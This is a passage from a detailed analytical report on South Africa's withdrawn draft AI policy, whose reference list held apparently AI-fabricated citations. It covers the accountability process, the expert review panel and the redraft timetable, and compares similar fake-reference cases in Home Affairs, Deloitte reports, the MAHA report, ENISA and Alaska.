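The account could still be partly true. If someone asked a chatbot to translate the document and adapt it for South Africa, the model might have adapted the bibliography too, replacing Chile with South Africa in the titles and changing the authors and journals to match. The Chilean references could then all have been genuine, and the fabrication would have occurred during translation. This is speculation, but the department could test it quickly by comparing the Spanish original with the English version. The department has not published either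 text or identified the document.

The 32 submissions on the 2024 Framework are another possible source. Someone who wrote to the department in late 2024 could easily have cited lawyers' recent articles on the framework alongside academic work about South Africa. If they had used a chatbot to find the academic work, their bibliography would have looked much like the eleven entries with quotation marks. An official summarising the submission could then have copied the bibliography into the draft. There is no direct evidence for this either, but it explains the mixture of real local commentary and invented research better than a document from Chile. The copies of the submissions that McCrindle requested would help to test this explanation.

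Schutters suggested a simpler explanation in Daily Maverick: the drafters had no access to paywalled academic libraries and asked a model to justify positions they already held. This is plausible, and lack of access would help explain why the list has so little genuine African research. But the article's one example is not in the published draft, and paywalls do not explain the failure to check the references, since journal contents pages are generally free to read.

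The department has named only one tool, ChatGPT. It has not disclosed the version, the officials' prompts or any saved conversation, or said who compiled the reference list. In early May the newspaper Rapport, citing senior government sources, named two officials as the focus of the investigation. MyBroadband asked both men and the department for comment but received no immediate reply.

### Where the entries could have been caught

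The opposition uMkhonto weSizwe Party found it damning that nobody in a long chain of officials, advisers, lawyers and senior managers had noticed the fabricated references before the document reached Malatsi, Daily News (2026) reported. Malatsi had earlier described the government's approach to compliance and consultation as "multi-layered", in ITWeb's words. But extra layers only help if at least one of them includes checking the references. If none does, each reviewer can reasonably assume that an earlier one has checked them.

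The best chance to catch the invented references was during drafting. If a chatbot had invented an article, whoever added it to the list would have found out immediately by trying to open it. If an official copied the entries from the Chilean document or a submission, that official could have checked them the same way. The drafter could also have marked the references as unverified. Malatsi told the committee that drafts sometimes carry such a disclaimer, but that this one had not.

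The department's internal review was the next chance to catch the invented references. Its managers had the clearest duty to check, because the later bodies were approving a finished policy. Finding out whether a journal article exists takes no expertise in AI, but the managers may have lacked the expertise to judge the policy's content, which may explain weak proposals. At a government technology conference in 2025, the department's AI policy lead described the policy's development as "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough", Schutters reported. When MPs asked in May whether the government had the capability to lead policy development on AI, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't."

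Even academics, who use reference lists every day, often skip this check. *GhostCite* surveyed academics and found that about 77% of those who review papers do not check the references thoroughly, and that 80% never suspect fake ones. Civil servants and ministers, who rarely use reference lists, were even less likely to look for invented articles.

Malatsi's office saw the draft several times. Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an ANC member of the committee, asked whether officials had used AI at any stage and whether a person had overseen it. Malatsi replied that there had been no "red flags" about undeclared AI use or the references while the ministry was working on the document. Goba reported that Malatsi had told a radio station in April that the department had relied on contributors' professional integrity, and that "there's a feeling of being misled". If the officials concealed their use of ChatGPT,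 he had some reason to feel misled. But his office could have caught the false references by looking them up, even without knowing about ChatGPT.

Malatsi also attributed the problem to a lack of internal systems for "AI authentication and verification". Verification matters more, because a tool that tries to detect AI-written text would be little help with a reference list, where genuine and invented entries follow the same conventions. A system that looks up each reference would catch false ones whether a model or a person had invented them.

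Cabinet was the last stage and the least likely to find the invented references, because its members had to decide whether they agreed with the policy. The directors-general and ministers who had considered the draft earlier had much the same task.

### Malatsi's account in September

Malatsi spoke about the subject again in September 2026, around the time of the annual GovTech conference. He told Daily Maverick that his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback ever since the first draft, Schutters reported on 21 September. Four days later, the news site iAfrica ran an article by Whitehead with Malatsi's admission that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" as its headline. The article called his remarks the clearest account yet of how the draft came about.

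The two statements are compatible, because a minister's office can argue with officials for months about new regulators and funding without reading the reference list in the last eight pages. The statements also go further than Malatsi's explanations in April, which put more emphasis on other people's failure to be honest with him. In September he conceded that nobody had questioned the list, which would have been a failure even if every official had disclosed using AI.

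His remark about the first draft also suggests a way to date the false entries. If the ministry commented on successive drafts, it should have copies of them. The earliest copy with the seven references would show roughly when someone added them, and the department's records could show who was working on the document at the time.

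## Who was held responsible, and the second draft

Malatsi promised "consequence management" on 26 April, and it began on 30 April, when Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, director-general of the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, announced that the department had placed two officials on precautionary suspension with immediate effect. The department does not appear to have announced any further action against an individual since.

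### The suspensions and the missing outcome

*Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, a 2026 ITWeb report by the journalist Admire Moyo (not the Stellenbosch deputy vice-chancellor of the same surname), quoted Jordan-Dyani's statement. *Two SA officials suspended following withdrawal of AI draft policy*, from the broadcaster Channel Africa, also drew on the statement, so the suspensions themselves are not in doubt. Jordan-Dyani blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools" and promised to communicate the outcome of the investigation.

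A precautionary suspension keeps officials away from work while their employer investigates. Jordan-Dyani later reminded MPs that it is not a finding of guilt. The department has not released the officials' names or confirmed that they are the two men the newspaper Rapport named as the focus of the investigation. A TechCentral headline caused some confusion about the number of officials by referring to "two more officials". The earlier two worked at the Department of Home Affairs, which had just suspended them over false references in its own white paper.

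Jordan-Dyani told the portfolio committee on 26 May that the investigation was in its final stages. The department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the disciplinary hearings, which it expected to begin within weeks. Moonstone reported that it intended to finish within 60 days. That period ended on 29 June if counted from the suspensions, or on 25 July if counted from the briefing. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published an inquiry report or announced the result of a hearing. The cases may have ended unannounced, with or without a penalty, or they may still be running. Labour law may justify keeping some details private, but Jordan-Dyani had promised MPs an update once the process was over.

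It is also unclear what the officials could be found guilty of. Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani told the committee that using AI was not misconduct in itself. They objected to its use without disclosure and to the failure to verify the sources. Adil Nchabeleng, an MP for the uMkhonto weSizwe Party, asked what guidelines the department had for using AI. In the answer ITWeb quoted, Malatsi said officials must disclose such use and that the department had lacked systems for catching those who did not, but he did not cite a rule that had been in force during the drafting.

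If there was no such rule, a charge of non-disclosure would be hard to prove. A charge of failing to check the references would be stronger, since officials are responsible for the accuracy of their work whatever software they use. But the department would first have to establish who compiled the list. The two officials acknowledged that ChatGPT had a part in the editing, which does not show who did.

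### Officials, director-general, minister or Cabinet

MPs on the committee feared that the two officials would become scapegoats for the department's lack of oversight. Jordan-Dyani denied any such intention. Malatsi partly agreed with the MPs, conceding that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

Whoever put the false entries into the draft policy is most directly responsible for them. Malatsi's original promise also covered quality assurance, but the department has not said whether the suspended officials drafted the document, checked it, or both. There may be nobody who has faced discipline for failing to check it.

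Jordan-Dyani was the obvious person to act against the officials because a director-general manages a department and handles discipline within it, but this also meant the department was investigating a failure of its own management. Home Affairs, by contrast, gave its disciplinary process to an outside law firm. Omega Shelembe, who signed the draft's foreword as acting director-general, has hardly featured in the public debate. The department has not explained what it expects a director-general to check before signing.

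Malatsi received most of the criticism. The day after the withdrawal, Daily Maverick (2026) wrote that the leadership questions "now all rest on" him. The ANC's MPs on the committee accused him of one of the most alarming failures of ministerial oversight in the recent history of South Africa's digital governance. In the 12 May budget debate, the MP Malebo Kobe said that any minister whose signature appeared on such a document "would have long resigned", Inside Politic reported.

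Malatsi did not resign. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy*, he accepted responsibility as the department's executive authority but also said that he felt misled. He can hold both positions, since a minister can be responsible for a department whose officials kept something from him.

The whole failure happened while Malatsi was minister, though. He had led the ministry since July 2024, and someone added the false entries after August 2024. He could have made sure that somebody looked up the journal articles, even if nobody expects a minister to do it personally. By his own account, the department had no system for this. There is no evidence that he knew about the false references before the weekend of the withdrawal, so the case for his resignation is weaker than the case for blaming him.

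In criticising the ANC, MyBroadband pointed out that Cabinet had approved the draft. This is a good reply to a statement that blamed only the minister and the department, but Cabinet's approval explains less about what went wrong, because checking the sources was the department's job.

### What Parliament asked for and what it got

In their statement of 28 April, the ANC MPs demanded that Malatsi appear before the committee "at the earliest available opportunity". They wanted a full account of the internal review, including which officials were responsible and what measures were taken against them. They also wanted a commitment that people would write the next draft, using real evidence and proper consultation.

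Malatsi wrote to Khusela Diko, the committee's chair, on the same day. He said he had instructed the director-general to conduct a full investigation, and he asked for a meeting "once the investigation and corrective plan have been finalised". The department says he sent this letter before the ANC published its demand (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*).

Both sides therefore wanted a hearing but disagreed about when to hold it. Waiting would have given Malatsi more facts to report. It would also have let the department decide when Parliament heard from it. No end to the investigation has been announced, so the committee might have waited for months.

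The committee met on 26 May, four weeks after the demand and before the investigation was over. In the notice for the meeting, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) listed the subjects on which the department was to account: the implications of the withdrawal, the way forward and consequence management. ITWeb reported that MPs found the presentation too brief and complained that it was about remedies instead of what had happened.

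They had a point, because on the most important matters, including where the references came from, Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani referred MPs to the unfinished investigation. The ANC got its hearing and some information about disciplinary steps, but it did not get the officials' names or a full account of the review.

### Mashinini's questions

Nomalanga Mashinini, a senior lecturer in cyber law at the University of the Witwatersrand, wanted the department to explain itself before it started a new draft. In an article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished, she argued that the false references were more than an embarrassment because readers could not verify the research behind the policy and could no longer trust information from an official source.

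Mashinini's main argument was that the department should meet the standards it proposed for others. The draft policy rested on accountability, transparency and explainability, and she held that these principles bind any institution that uses AI, including one writing a public document. She applied these principles to her own article in a note below it, where she disclosed that she had used the AI model Claude to make her text more readable and took full responsibility for the contents.

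The draft's provisions did not strictly require the disclosures she asked for, but her questions are the right ones all the same. This is how far the department had answered them by early December 2026:

| Mashinini's question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Which tool did the department use? | ChatGPT, for editing; no confirmation that it produced the references |
| Who used it? | Two unnamed officials acknowledged its use; no word on who compiled the list |
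| At which stage? | During editing, with no dates |
| Which sections do the false sources affect? | No answer |
| Did AI generate the literature review, the founding values or the synthesis of public comments? | No answer |

The first three answers are incomplete because they cover the editing but don't explain the references, which are the subject of the scandal. Jordan-Dyani tried to explain the references with her remark about a document from Chile, but she left the explanation to the investigation.

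Readers can only partly answer the fourth question from the draft's footnotes. Footnote 23 is the only one that links an apparently false source to a particular statement, but officials could have relied on an invented summary of research without citing it. She asked for a section-by-section review, but the department does not appear to have published one.

Mashinini was too generous to the draft when she wrote that the public comments, unlike the false sources, had a verifiable record. The reference list shows who made submissions on the 2024 Framework, but not whether the drafters summarised them fairly. To check that, a reader needs the submissions themselves, which McCrindle had requested in April.

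Jordan-Dyani told MPs that public service rules and labour law limited what the department could disclose. That is a fair reason to withhold the officials' names while a disciplinary case is open, but not to withhold the Chilean document, the version of ChatGPT or the dates on which officials used it, since the department could disclose these without identifying anyone.

Mashinini also wanted the next draft to do more about generative AI, including fake images, voices and videos. She proposed giving one body a specific mandate over synthetic media and the integrity of information. She argued that this would not require a new institution, because existing regulators already have overlapping powers, though they lack agreed definitions and remedies.

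### The expert panel

The department set up an expert review panel before it had the answers. Malatsi announced the panel on 12 May, while presenting the department's budget of 2.55 billion rand to Parliament. The CSIR (2026), a state research council that employs one of the members, gave 1 May as the panel's effective date, the day after Jordan-Dyani announced the suspensions.

Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, chairs the panel. Its other six members are:

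- Vukosi Marivate, who directs the University of Pretoria's institute for data science and AI
- Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town
- Heather Irvine, co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans
- Tshepo Feela, a commissioner at the National Planning Commission
- Jabu Mtsweni, head of the CSIR's cyber and information security centre
- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate who specialises in digital governance

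They work without pay, and the department covers only costs such as transport and venues. They had to declare conflicts of interest. Irvine's presence should help with entry 7 in the old reference list, a newspaper article attributed to Bowmans that nobody has confirmed exists. Her colleagues should be able to establish quickly whether it does.

The panel advises the minister, and the department writes the new draft. Mzekandaba listed the panel's five tasks. It is to judge whether the withdrawn draft's positions and evidence are sound, and to identify what the department should revise, expand or remove. It is also to recommend "verified, published sources" to replace the fictitious ones, and to give written opinions when the minister asks for them. Finally, it is to review the new draft and report whether the department has followed its recommendations and whether any serious concerns remain.

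The power to recommend removal matters because it lets the panel reject a proposal for which it finds no good evidence. But the members must also assess the policy against the department's "framing document", which sets out the government's priorities, and the minister is free to ignore their advice. If the department published the panel's final opinion with the new draft, the public could see how much influence the panel had, but the department has not said it will do so.

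MPs questioned how Malatsi had chosen the panel members and why he had not called a larger meeting of interested groups instead. Malatsi replied that the panel combined expertise in academia, governance, technology and cyber security, and that the department would still consult others. Rejoice Malisa-van der Walt, a research fellow at Stellenbosch University's Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, also noted in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy* (2026) that Malatsi had "hand-picked" the seven. A heading on her article, published in August, called for the revised draft to win back public trust.

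There is little doubt that the members are qualified, but the minister whose oversight failed chose them to review the result, and they report to him. A panel answering to Parliament would have been more independent, though probably slower to set up.

### Safeguards on sources

The department has announced three safeguards besides the panel. One is an internal policy on responsible AI use, meant to cover disclosure, validation and accountability. According to Mzekandaba, Jordan-Dyani said on 26 May that the department was already enforcing the policy and that it had passed through the department's governance structures. Moonstone, reporting on the same meeting, wrote instead that the department had begun developing it. Perhaps a first version was in force while work on a fuller one continued.

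Jordan-Dyani also wanted verification systems that would not depend on officials admitting they had used AI. This is the most useful of the three ideas, because the false references got through when nobody disclosed anything. She did not say what the systems would consist of or when they would be ready. The third measure is to work with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance for other departments.

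None of this is a stated rule that someone must open every source before a document leaves the department. The department could adopt such a rule without new technology, by requiring a working link or a copy on file for each reference and naming the official who checked it. It could also publish the links with the next draft so that readers could check them too.

### The timetable

When Malatsi announced the panel, he gave no date for a new draft. The dates came two weeks later and have since moved:

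| Date of report | Target |
|---|---|
| 26 May 2026 | Draft to Cabinet by November 2026, publication for comment in January 2027, final policy by the end of March 2027 |
| 21 September 2026 | Draft to Cabinet by the end of March 2027 |
| 31 October 2026 | Publication for comment no earlier than March 2027 |

Under the May plan, the panel would conduct its review in July and August, the department would draft the text in August and September, and Cabinet would consider it in November and December. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reported the publication date internationally.

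The last step was never realistic. The first draft had a comment period of about 60 days. Even if the department had published the second draft on 1 January, with the same comment period, comments would have closed in early March, leaving about four weeks to read them, revise the text and get Cabinet's final approval. The department had needed more than a year to turn the submissions on the 2024 Framework into a draft.

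By September, the end of March 2027 had become the deadline for the draft only. Schutters reported from the GovTech conference that Malatsi was committed to putting it before Cabinet by then, and Whitehead described the redraft as "slipping to March 2027". In October, an official said that the public would not see the text until Cabinet had approved it for comment, which was not due before March (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

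If the department meets that date, the second draft will appear about eleven months after the first. Another 60-day comment period would run into May 2027, so the final policy would come in the 2027/28 financial year at the earliest. In May 2026, the department was still aiming for 2026/27.

Keeping the draft confidential until Cabinet approves it is normal, but it limits outside checking. The false references in the first draft passed every internal stage, and outsiders found them within two weeks of publication. The panel may be the only outside body to see the second draft's reference list before Cabinet does.

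### No mandate to brief MPs

Under the May timetable, the new draft was due to reach Cabinet in November. In mid-November the department was still redrafting it while Malatsi was in California with Ramaphosa's delegation, according to *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley* (Patel, 2026).

The officials rewriting the policy then told the portfolio committee that they had no mandate to brief it. *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026) reported this on 24 November, as did *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). Officials need authority from their superiors to speak for a department, so they may have had no choice, but Malatsi or Jordan-Dyani could have given them that authority or come in person. After the fabricated references in the first draft, the department had good reason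 to tell MPs at least how it was checking the sources, which it could have done without revealing its proposals.

At the same meeting the committee considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Unlike the policy, an Act could bind companies directly, and Parliament would have to pass it. The Constitution allows National Assembly committees to introduce bills, so MPs could start on one without waiting for the department's second draft.

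## Fabricated references in other government documents

On 30 April, four days after Malatsi announced the withdrawal of the draft AI policy, South Africa's Department of Home Affairs suspended an official over false references in one of its own policies. It withdrew the reference list but kept the policy. Public bodies in other countries have mostly kept their documents too and corrected the references.

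### The Home Affairs white paper

The Revised White Paper on Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection sets out policy that the South African government intends to turn into law. It would let the state reject asylum seekers who had deliberately travelled through other safe countries, and introduce a points system for foreigners who want citizenship. The Minister of Home Affairs, Leon Schreiber, belongs to the DA, like Malatsi.

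News24 found the false references in this document too and alerted the department, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* credited the minister, Schreiber, with flagging them, but he was probably relaying what the journalists had told the department.

The white paper had a much larger share of fake references than the draft AI policy. Bettencourt reported in *Home affairs chops bosses for fake AI policy research* that News24 checked 148 references and counted 102 as fake. That is 69% of the list, compared with about 9% for the draft AI policy, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Some of the white paper's references could not be found at all, and some linked to pages that do not exist, but others gave the title of a real work with the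 wrong authors and date. If the 102 include references of this last kind, as seems likely, the number of works that do not exist is lower.

Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town, who checked the document, thought it "very likely" that an AI tool had compiled the reference list. Because so many of the references were fake, he also suspected that the authors had misused the genuine ones. His suspicion is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing the genuine sources with the text.

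In its statement *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the Department of Home Affairs called the references apparent "hallucinations" and apologised for an "unacceptable oversight". It suspended a chief director that Thursday and said that on the following Monday, 4 May, it would suspend a director involved in the drafting. The communications department suspended two of its own officials the same day, and BusinessTech reported that this announcement followed the one from Home Affairs.

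The department said that someone had generated the references and attached them "after the fact", and cited as evidence that the text does not refer to them. The missing citations show that no sentence openly depends on the list, but they are weak evidence of when someone added it, because a drafter can also compile a list early and never link it to the text. The department did not say what research the drafters had used instead.

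It also argued that the white paper still "accurately" reflected the government's position, which had come out of public consultation and work across several departments. This defence suits an immigration policy better than a scientific report, since a government can decide whom to admit without citing research. But by attaching 148 references, the department had told readers that research supported its choices, and once it withdrew the list, they had no way to check that.

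### The review of older documents

Home Affairs appointed two independent law firms, one to manage the disciplinary process and the other to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022. The department said the first large language model was released to the public on that date. In fact, OpenAI released ChatGPT that day, as iAfrica pointed out, and the public could already use other language models. The date is still a sensible starting point because few officials would have used such a tool before ChatGPT.

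This response was more thorough than that of the communications department, whose announced safeguards apply only to future documents. Two departments had published false references within a month without noticing, so documents that no journalist had checked could well contain more. Home Affairs also promised to add AI checks and declarations to its internal approval process.

The department does not appear to have published the review's findings by early December 2026, seven months after announcing it. The result of the disciplinary process is also unknown. On 30 November, SAnews' *Home Affairs dismisses four officials for serious misconduct* (2026) reported four dismissals and five written warnings. The department presented these as part of a crackdown on corruption and misconduct and did not mention the white paper, so the report does not show whether the two suspended officials were among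 those disciplined.

On 15 May, two weeks after the suspensions, Schreiber told MPs that the department would now convert the white paper into a draft bill, according to the debate record in the Parliament of South Africa's *Unrevised Hansard* (2026). He did not mention the references in that speech.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In the best-documented foreign case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. The final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review reported that academics suspected the review contained AI-generated material. A letter from Deloitte to the Department of Finance shows that the two were discussing the article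 three days later.

The academics alleged that the report contained fabricated quotations and fake references. In September Deloitte confirmed that generative AI had produced "inaccurate outputs", which led to errors in the footnotes and reference list. The Australian Financial Review (2025) later counted 59 potentially inaccurate references, a broader category than invented works. It reported that critics had also pointed to non-existent laws and a misnamed judge.

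Deloitte's corrected version was published on 3 October. This time the firm checked the citations by hand, and it told officials it had used no AI to review the defective report, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The recommendations did not change. The employment department said the "substance" of the review remained, and Deloitte said it stood by its findings. These responses were similar to the South African communications department's first reply to News24, but Deloitte had already produced a corrected report by then.

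Accounts of the refund conflict. HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reported that Deloitte returned 98,000 of the 440,000 Australian dollars, or 22%. An article republished by iAfrica gave the refund as 290,000 dollars, but the lawyers Hutchinson and Booton (2026) gave that figure as the price of the whole report. Since 440,000 Australian dollars were worth roughly 290,000 US dollars, someone probably mistook the converted price for the refund. The lower figure is therefore more credible, and it means the government still paid 342,000 Australian dollars, unless it recovered more later. The Department of Finance was reportedly considering further claims.

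The refund was possible because the government had bought the report from a contractor. A department that writes its own policy can only discipline its staff. Deloitte also disciplined its staff, and the unnamed partner in charge of the report was to leave the firm.

### Newfoundland and Labrador

In November 2025, The Independent reported that generative AI had put fake citations into another Deloitte report, on health care for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report was 526 pages long and cost 1.2 million dollars, according to iAfrica, which did not give the number of fake citations. Deloitte corrected the citations and reissued the report.

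Contracts also changed as a result. iAfrica reported that the Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and that it can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. This gives officials a reason to check a consultant's sources more closely, and grounds to claim a breach of contract if the consultant concealed its use of AI. The requirement would not catch a false reference by itself, because a firm could disclose its use of AI correctly and still deliver a report whose cited sources nobody had opened.

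### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The Trump administration released a report on children's health in May 2025. Its references included some studies that do not exist and gave the wrong authors or journals for others. iAfrica reported that The Washington Post found a marker in some of the web addresses that often indicates text copied from ChatGPT.

A marker like this is more direct evidence of AI use than anything in the South African draft, whose seven suspect entries have no web addresses that could contain one. But it only suggests that someone took a link from ChatGPT, so a reader still has to check whether the linked study is real.

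White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt called the errors "formatting issues" and promised a corrected report, which appeared a few hours later. That was enough time to delete or replace references, but very little time to reconsider the claims they had supported.

### The EU's cybersecurity agency

ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, admitted that two threat reports it published in 2025 contained sources hallucinated by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a public university in Germany, had found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect, according to iAfrica's summary of findings in the magazine Der Spiegel.

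The 26 incorrect footnotes are about 5% of the total, a lower share than in the South African draft, and "incorrect" may again include mistakes in references to real works. iAfrica nevertheless described the two reports as "riddled" with hallucinated sources. Even 26 bad footnotes are serious in a threat report because readers use footnotes to judge whether a reported attack happened as described.

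Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law and data ethics, blamed ENISA's procedures more than its staff's skills. She said the agency had no "mandatory verification step" and no clear rule on AI use, and noted its budget of 27 million euros. Much the same criticism applies to South Africa's communications department. iAfrica did not report whether ENISA corrected the two publications, and nothing suggests that it withdrew them.

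### Alaska's school phone policy

In an early case, from 2024, Alaska's education department posted a draft resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools, which the state's education board was to vote on. Of the documents in this section, it relied most heavily on its false references. Four of its six citations were to journal articles that did not exist. The Alaska Beacon, a local news site, discovered this, and Route Fifty ran its account nationally as *A top state official used AI to draft public policy*.

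The journals were real, but the cited issues did not contain the articles, and the resolution's links led to other work. The link for a supposed study on how banning phones improves students' performance, for example, led to an article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook" in the same journal. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, recognised the combination of a real journal, a plausible name and a non-existent article as typical of language models. Most of the suspect entries in South Africa's draft follow the same pattern, but they lack the links that made Alaska's easy to expose.

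The department's explanation changed over several days. Its spokesperson, Bryan Zadalis, first called the sources "placeholders" that staff had used while they reviewed the final ones. He later said that he had written the draft himself and that the education commissioner, Deena Bishop, had then put it into an AI tool to look for additional sources. Bishop confirmed using AI to create the citations and said the department had posted a first draft by mistake. Writers normally make placeholders easy to recognise, whereas a full reference with a title, a journal and a link looks finished, so a colleague would have no reason to replace it.

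Bishop said she had noticed the error before the board met and had sent members correct citations. The board adopted the resolution, but the version she said they had voted on still cited a fictitious 2019 study for the claim that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and better results. The new link next to that citation led to a real study of mental health, which did not cover academic results.

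When Alaska's officials tried to replace fictitious sources with real ones, they cited a real article for a claim it did not support. South Africa's expert panel could make the same mistake when it looks for real sources to replace the fictitious ones in the draft AI policy.

Bishop saw "nothing nefarious" in the episode and no harm from it. The practical effect was limited because the resolution only required the department to write a model policy, but the board still voted without a sound source for a factual claim about schoolchildren.

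### The cases compared

| Document | Who found the fault | False or faulty references | AI use admitted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska phone resolution, 2024 | Alaska Beacon | 4 of 6 | Yes | Partly corrected; adopted |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report, 2025 | Journalists | Several; no total | No; "formatting issues" | Corrected within hours |
| Deloitte report, Australia, 2025 | Academics | 59 potentially inaccurate | Yes | Corrected; partial refund |
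| Deloitte report, Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025 | The Independent | No total | AI use reported by The Independent | Corrected |
| ENISA threat reports, 2025 | German researchers | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | Yes | No withdrawal reported |
| Home Affairs white paper, 2026 | News24 | 102 of 148 | "Apparent" hallucinations; cause under investigation | List withdrawn; text kept |
| Draft AI policy, 2026 | A tipster, Article One and News24 | At least 6 of 67 | Yes, for editing | Withdrawn in full |

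In every case, people outside the responsible body exposed the fabricated references. Bishop may have noticed them independently in Alaska, but the public learned of them from a reporter. Several of the bodies at first played down invented sources as problems of presentation, calling them "placeholders", "formatting issues" or, in the South African department's case, "minor referencing discrepancies". Home Affairs was an exception, perhaps because it had just seen another department's denial fail within days.

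The severity of the fabrication does not explain which documents were withdrawn. The white paper had far more false references than the draft AI policy, both in number and as a share of the list, but Home Affairs kept it. Alaska's resolution cited invented studies to support specific claims, and the board adopted it. South Africa withdrew the draft AI policy even though none of its seven suspect references supports a particular sentence.

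### Whether South Africa was the first to withdraw a document

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) compared South Africa with the American, Australian, Canadian and European cases above. Bhattacharya reported it for Rest of World, a news organisation that covers technology outside the West. The text that iAfrica carried by early May described the withdrawal as the first time a government had "formally withdrawn an official document over AI hallucinations".

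The word "formally" was premature because the Gazette notice that ITWeb reported did not appear until 12 June. It was accurate by 14 June, when the Indian news site Scroll.in published Bhattacharya's article.

The rest of the claim depends on what counts as a withdrawal. Alaska's education department and the White House both replaced a faulty document with a corrected one, which took the original out of use. If that counts, Alaska withdrew its document more than a year before South Africa did. Bhattacharya evidently meant that a government had given up the whole document without having a corrected version ready, which did not happen in any of the other cases in the table.

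However, six other cases are too few to establish a world first. Bhattacharya's article does not describe a systematic search, and such a search would be difficult. A town council or school board could have dropped a report for this reason without anyone outside the area hearing about it, and a ministry could have quietly removed one from its website. The article has other slips, including the probable error about Deloitte's refund and a muddled statement that South Africa would have been the first African nation to set up an AI ethics board "outside the West".

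The claim is plausible if narrowed to say that South Africa is the first country known to have withdrawn an entire national policy document because of references that AI had apparently invented. Nobody seems to have produced an earlier example, but there seems to have been no thorough search for one.

### Why this document was withdrawn and others were not

The white paper is the most useful comparison with the draft AI policy because their circumstances were so similar. Both documents came from departments under DA ministers, Cabinet approved both in the same round of meetings, and News24 reported false references in both within a week. But Malatsi withdrew the AI policy, while Schreiber prepared to turn the white paper into a bill.

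The documents were at different stages. The draft AI policy was out for comment and had no legal effect, so the department lost time by withdrawing it but did not disrupt anything in force. The white paper had been through consultation and the next step was legislation, so withdrawing it would have delayed a major government programme. The American and Australian documents were also finished reports that their owners wanted to keep using.

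South Africa's policy was easier to withdraw because it was a draft, but it was also easier to correct, since the department was going to revise the text anyway. Alaska's resolution was also a draft when the state's department posted it, and officials there changed the references and carried on, so something else must have made a correction look inadequate in South Africa.

The most obvious explanation is the policy's subject. The communications department was asking the public to trust it to regulate AI, and its own document seemed to show that it could not supervise a chatbot. An immigration department that publishes fabricated references looks careless, but not unqualified to make immigration policy. DLA Piper remarked that the AI tools the policy "sought to govern" had apparently generated it. That was overstated, but it shows how the affair looked to the companies the department hoped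 to regulate.

Embarrassment over the subject was also not enough by itself to cause a withdrawal. ENISA exists to give reliable advice on digital threats, so false sources damaged its authority in much the same way, but it does not appear to have withdrawn its reports, which were finished publications. The South African draft was the only document in the table that was both about AI and still open for comment.

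Party politics affected the two South African documents differently. The DA had promoted modern technology to make government more efficient, and Daily Investor wrote that this enthusiasm had "come back to bite it". That criticism applied to both ministers. *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucations* (Mokwena, 2026) quoted members of the public who thought Schreiber should answer for the white paper, and one who complained that the coverage was letting a DA minister "off the hook".

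But the ANC wanted different things from the two ministers. Its MP Khusela Diko had demanded that Malatsi scrap the draft. In the Home Affairs debate on 15 May, the ANC's Mosa Chabane, who chairs that department's committee, supported the budget and said the party had called on Cabinet to "fast-track" the bill based on the white paper, according to the Parliament of South Africa. Other parties in the debate also pressed for tighter immigration control. The white paper could survive a bad reference list because the minister's main rivals wanted it made law, while hardly anyone in Parliament was defending the draft AI policy.

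The two documents differed in stage, subject and political support, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor mattered. The most likely explanation is that a quiet correction was hard to defend in a policy about AI, the ANC's demands made delay politically damaging for Malatsi, and he could withdraw the draft at that early stage without losing a policy already in force. The number of false references probably mattered least. News24 had confirmed only a handful when Malatsi withdrew the draft, while Schreiber kept a white paper with more than a hundred.
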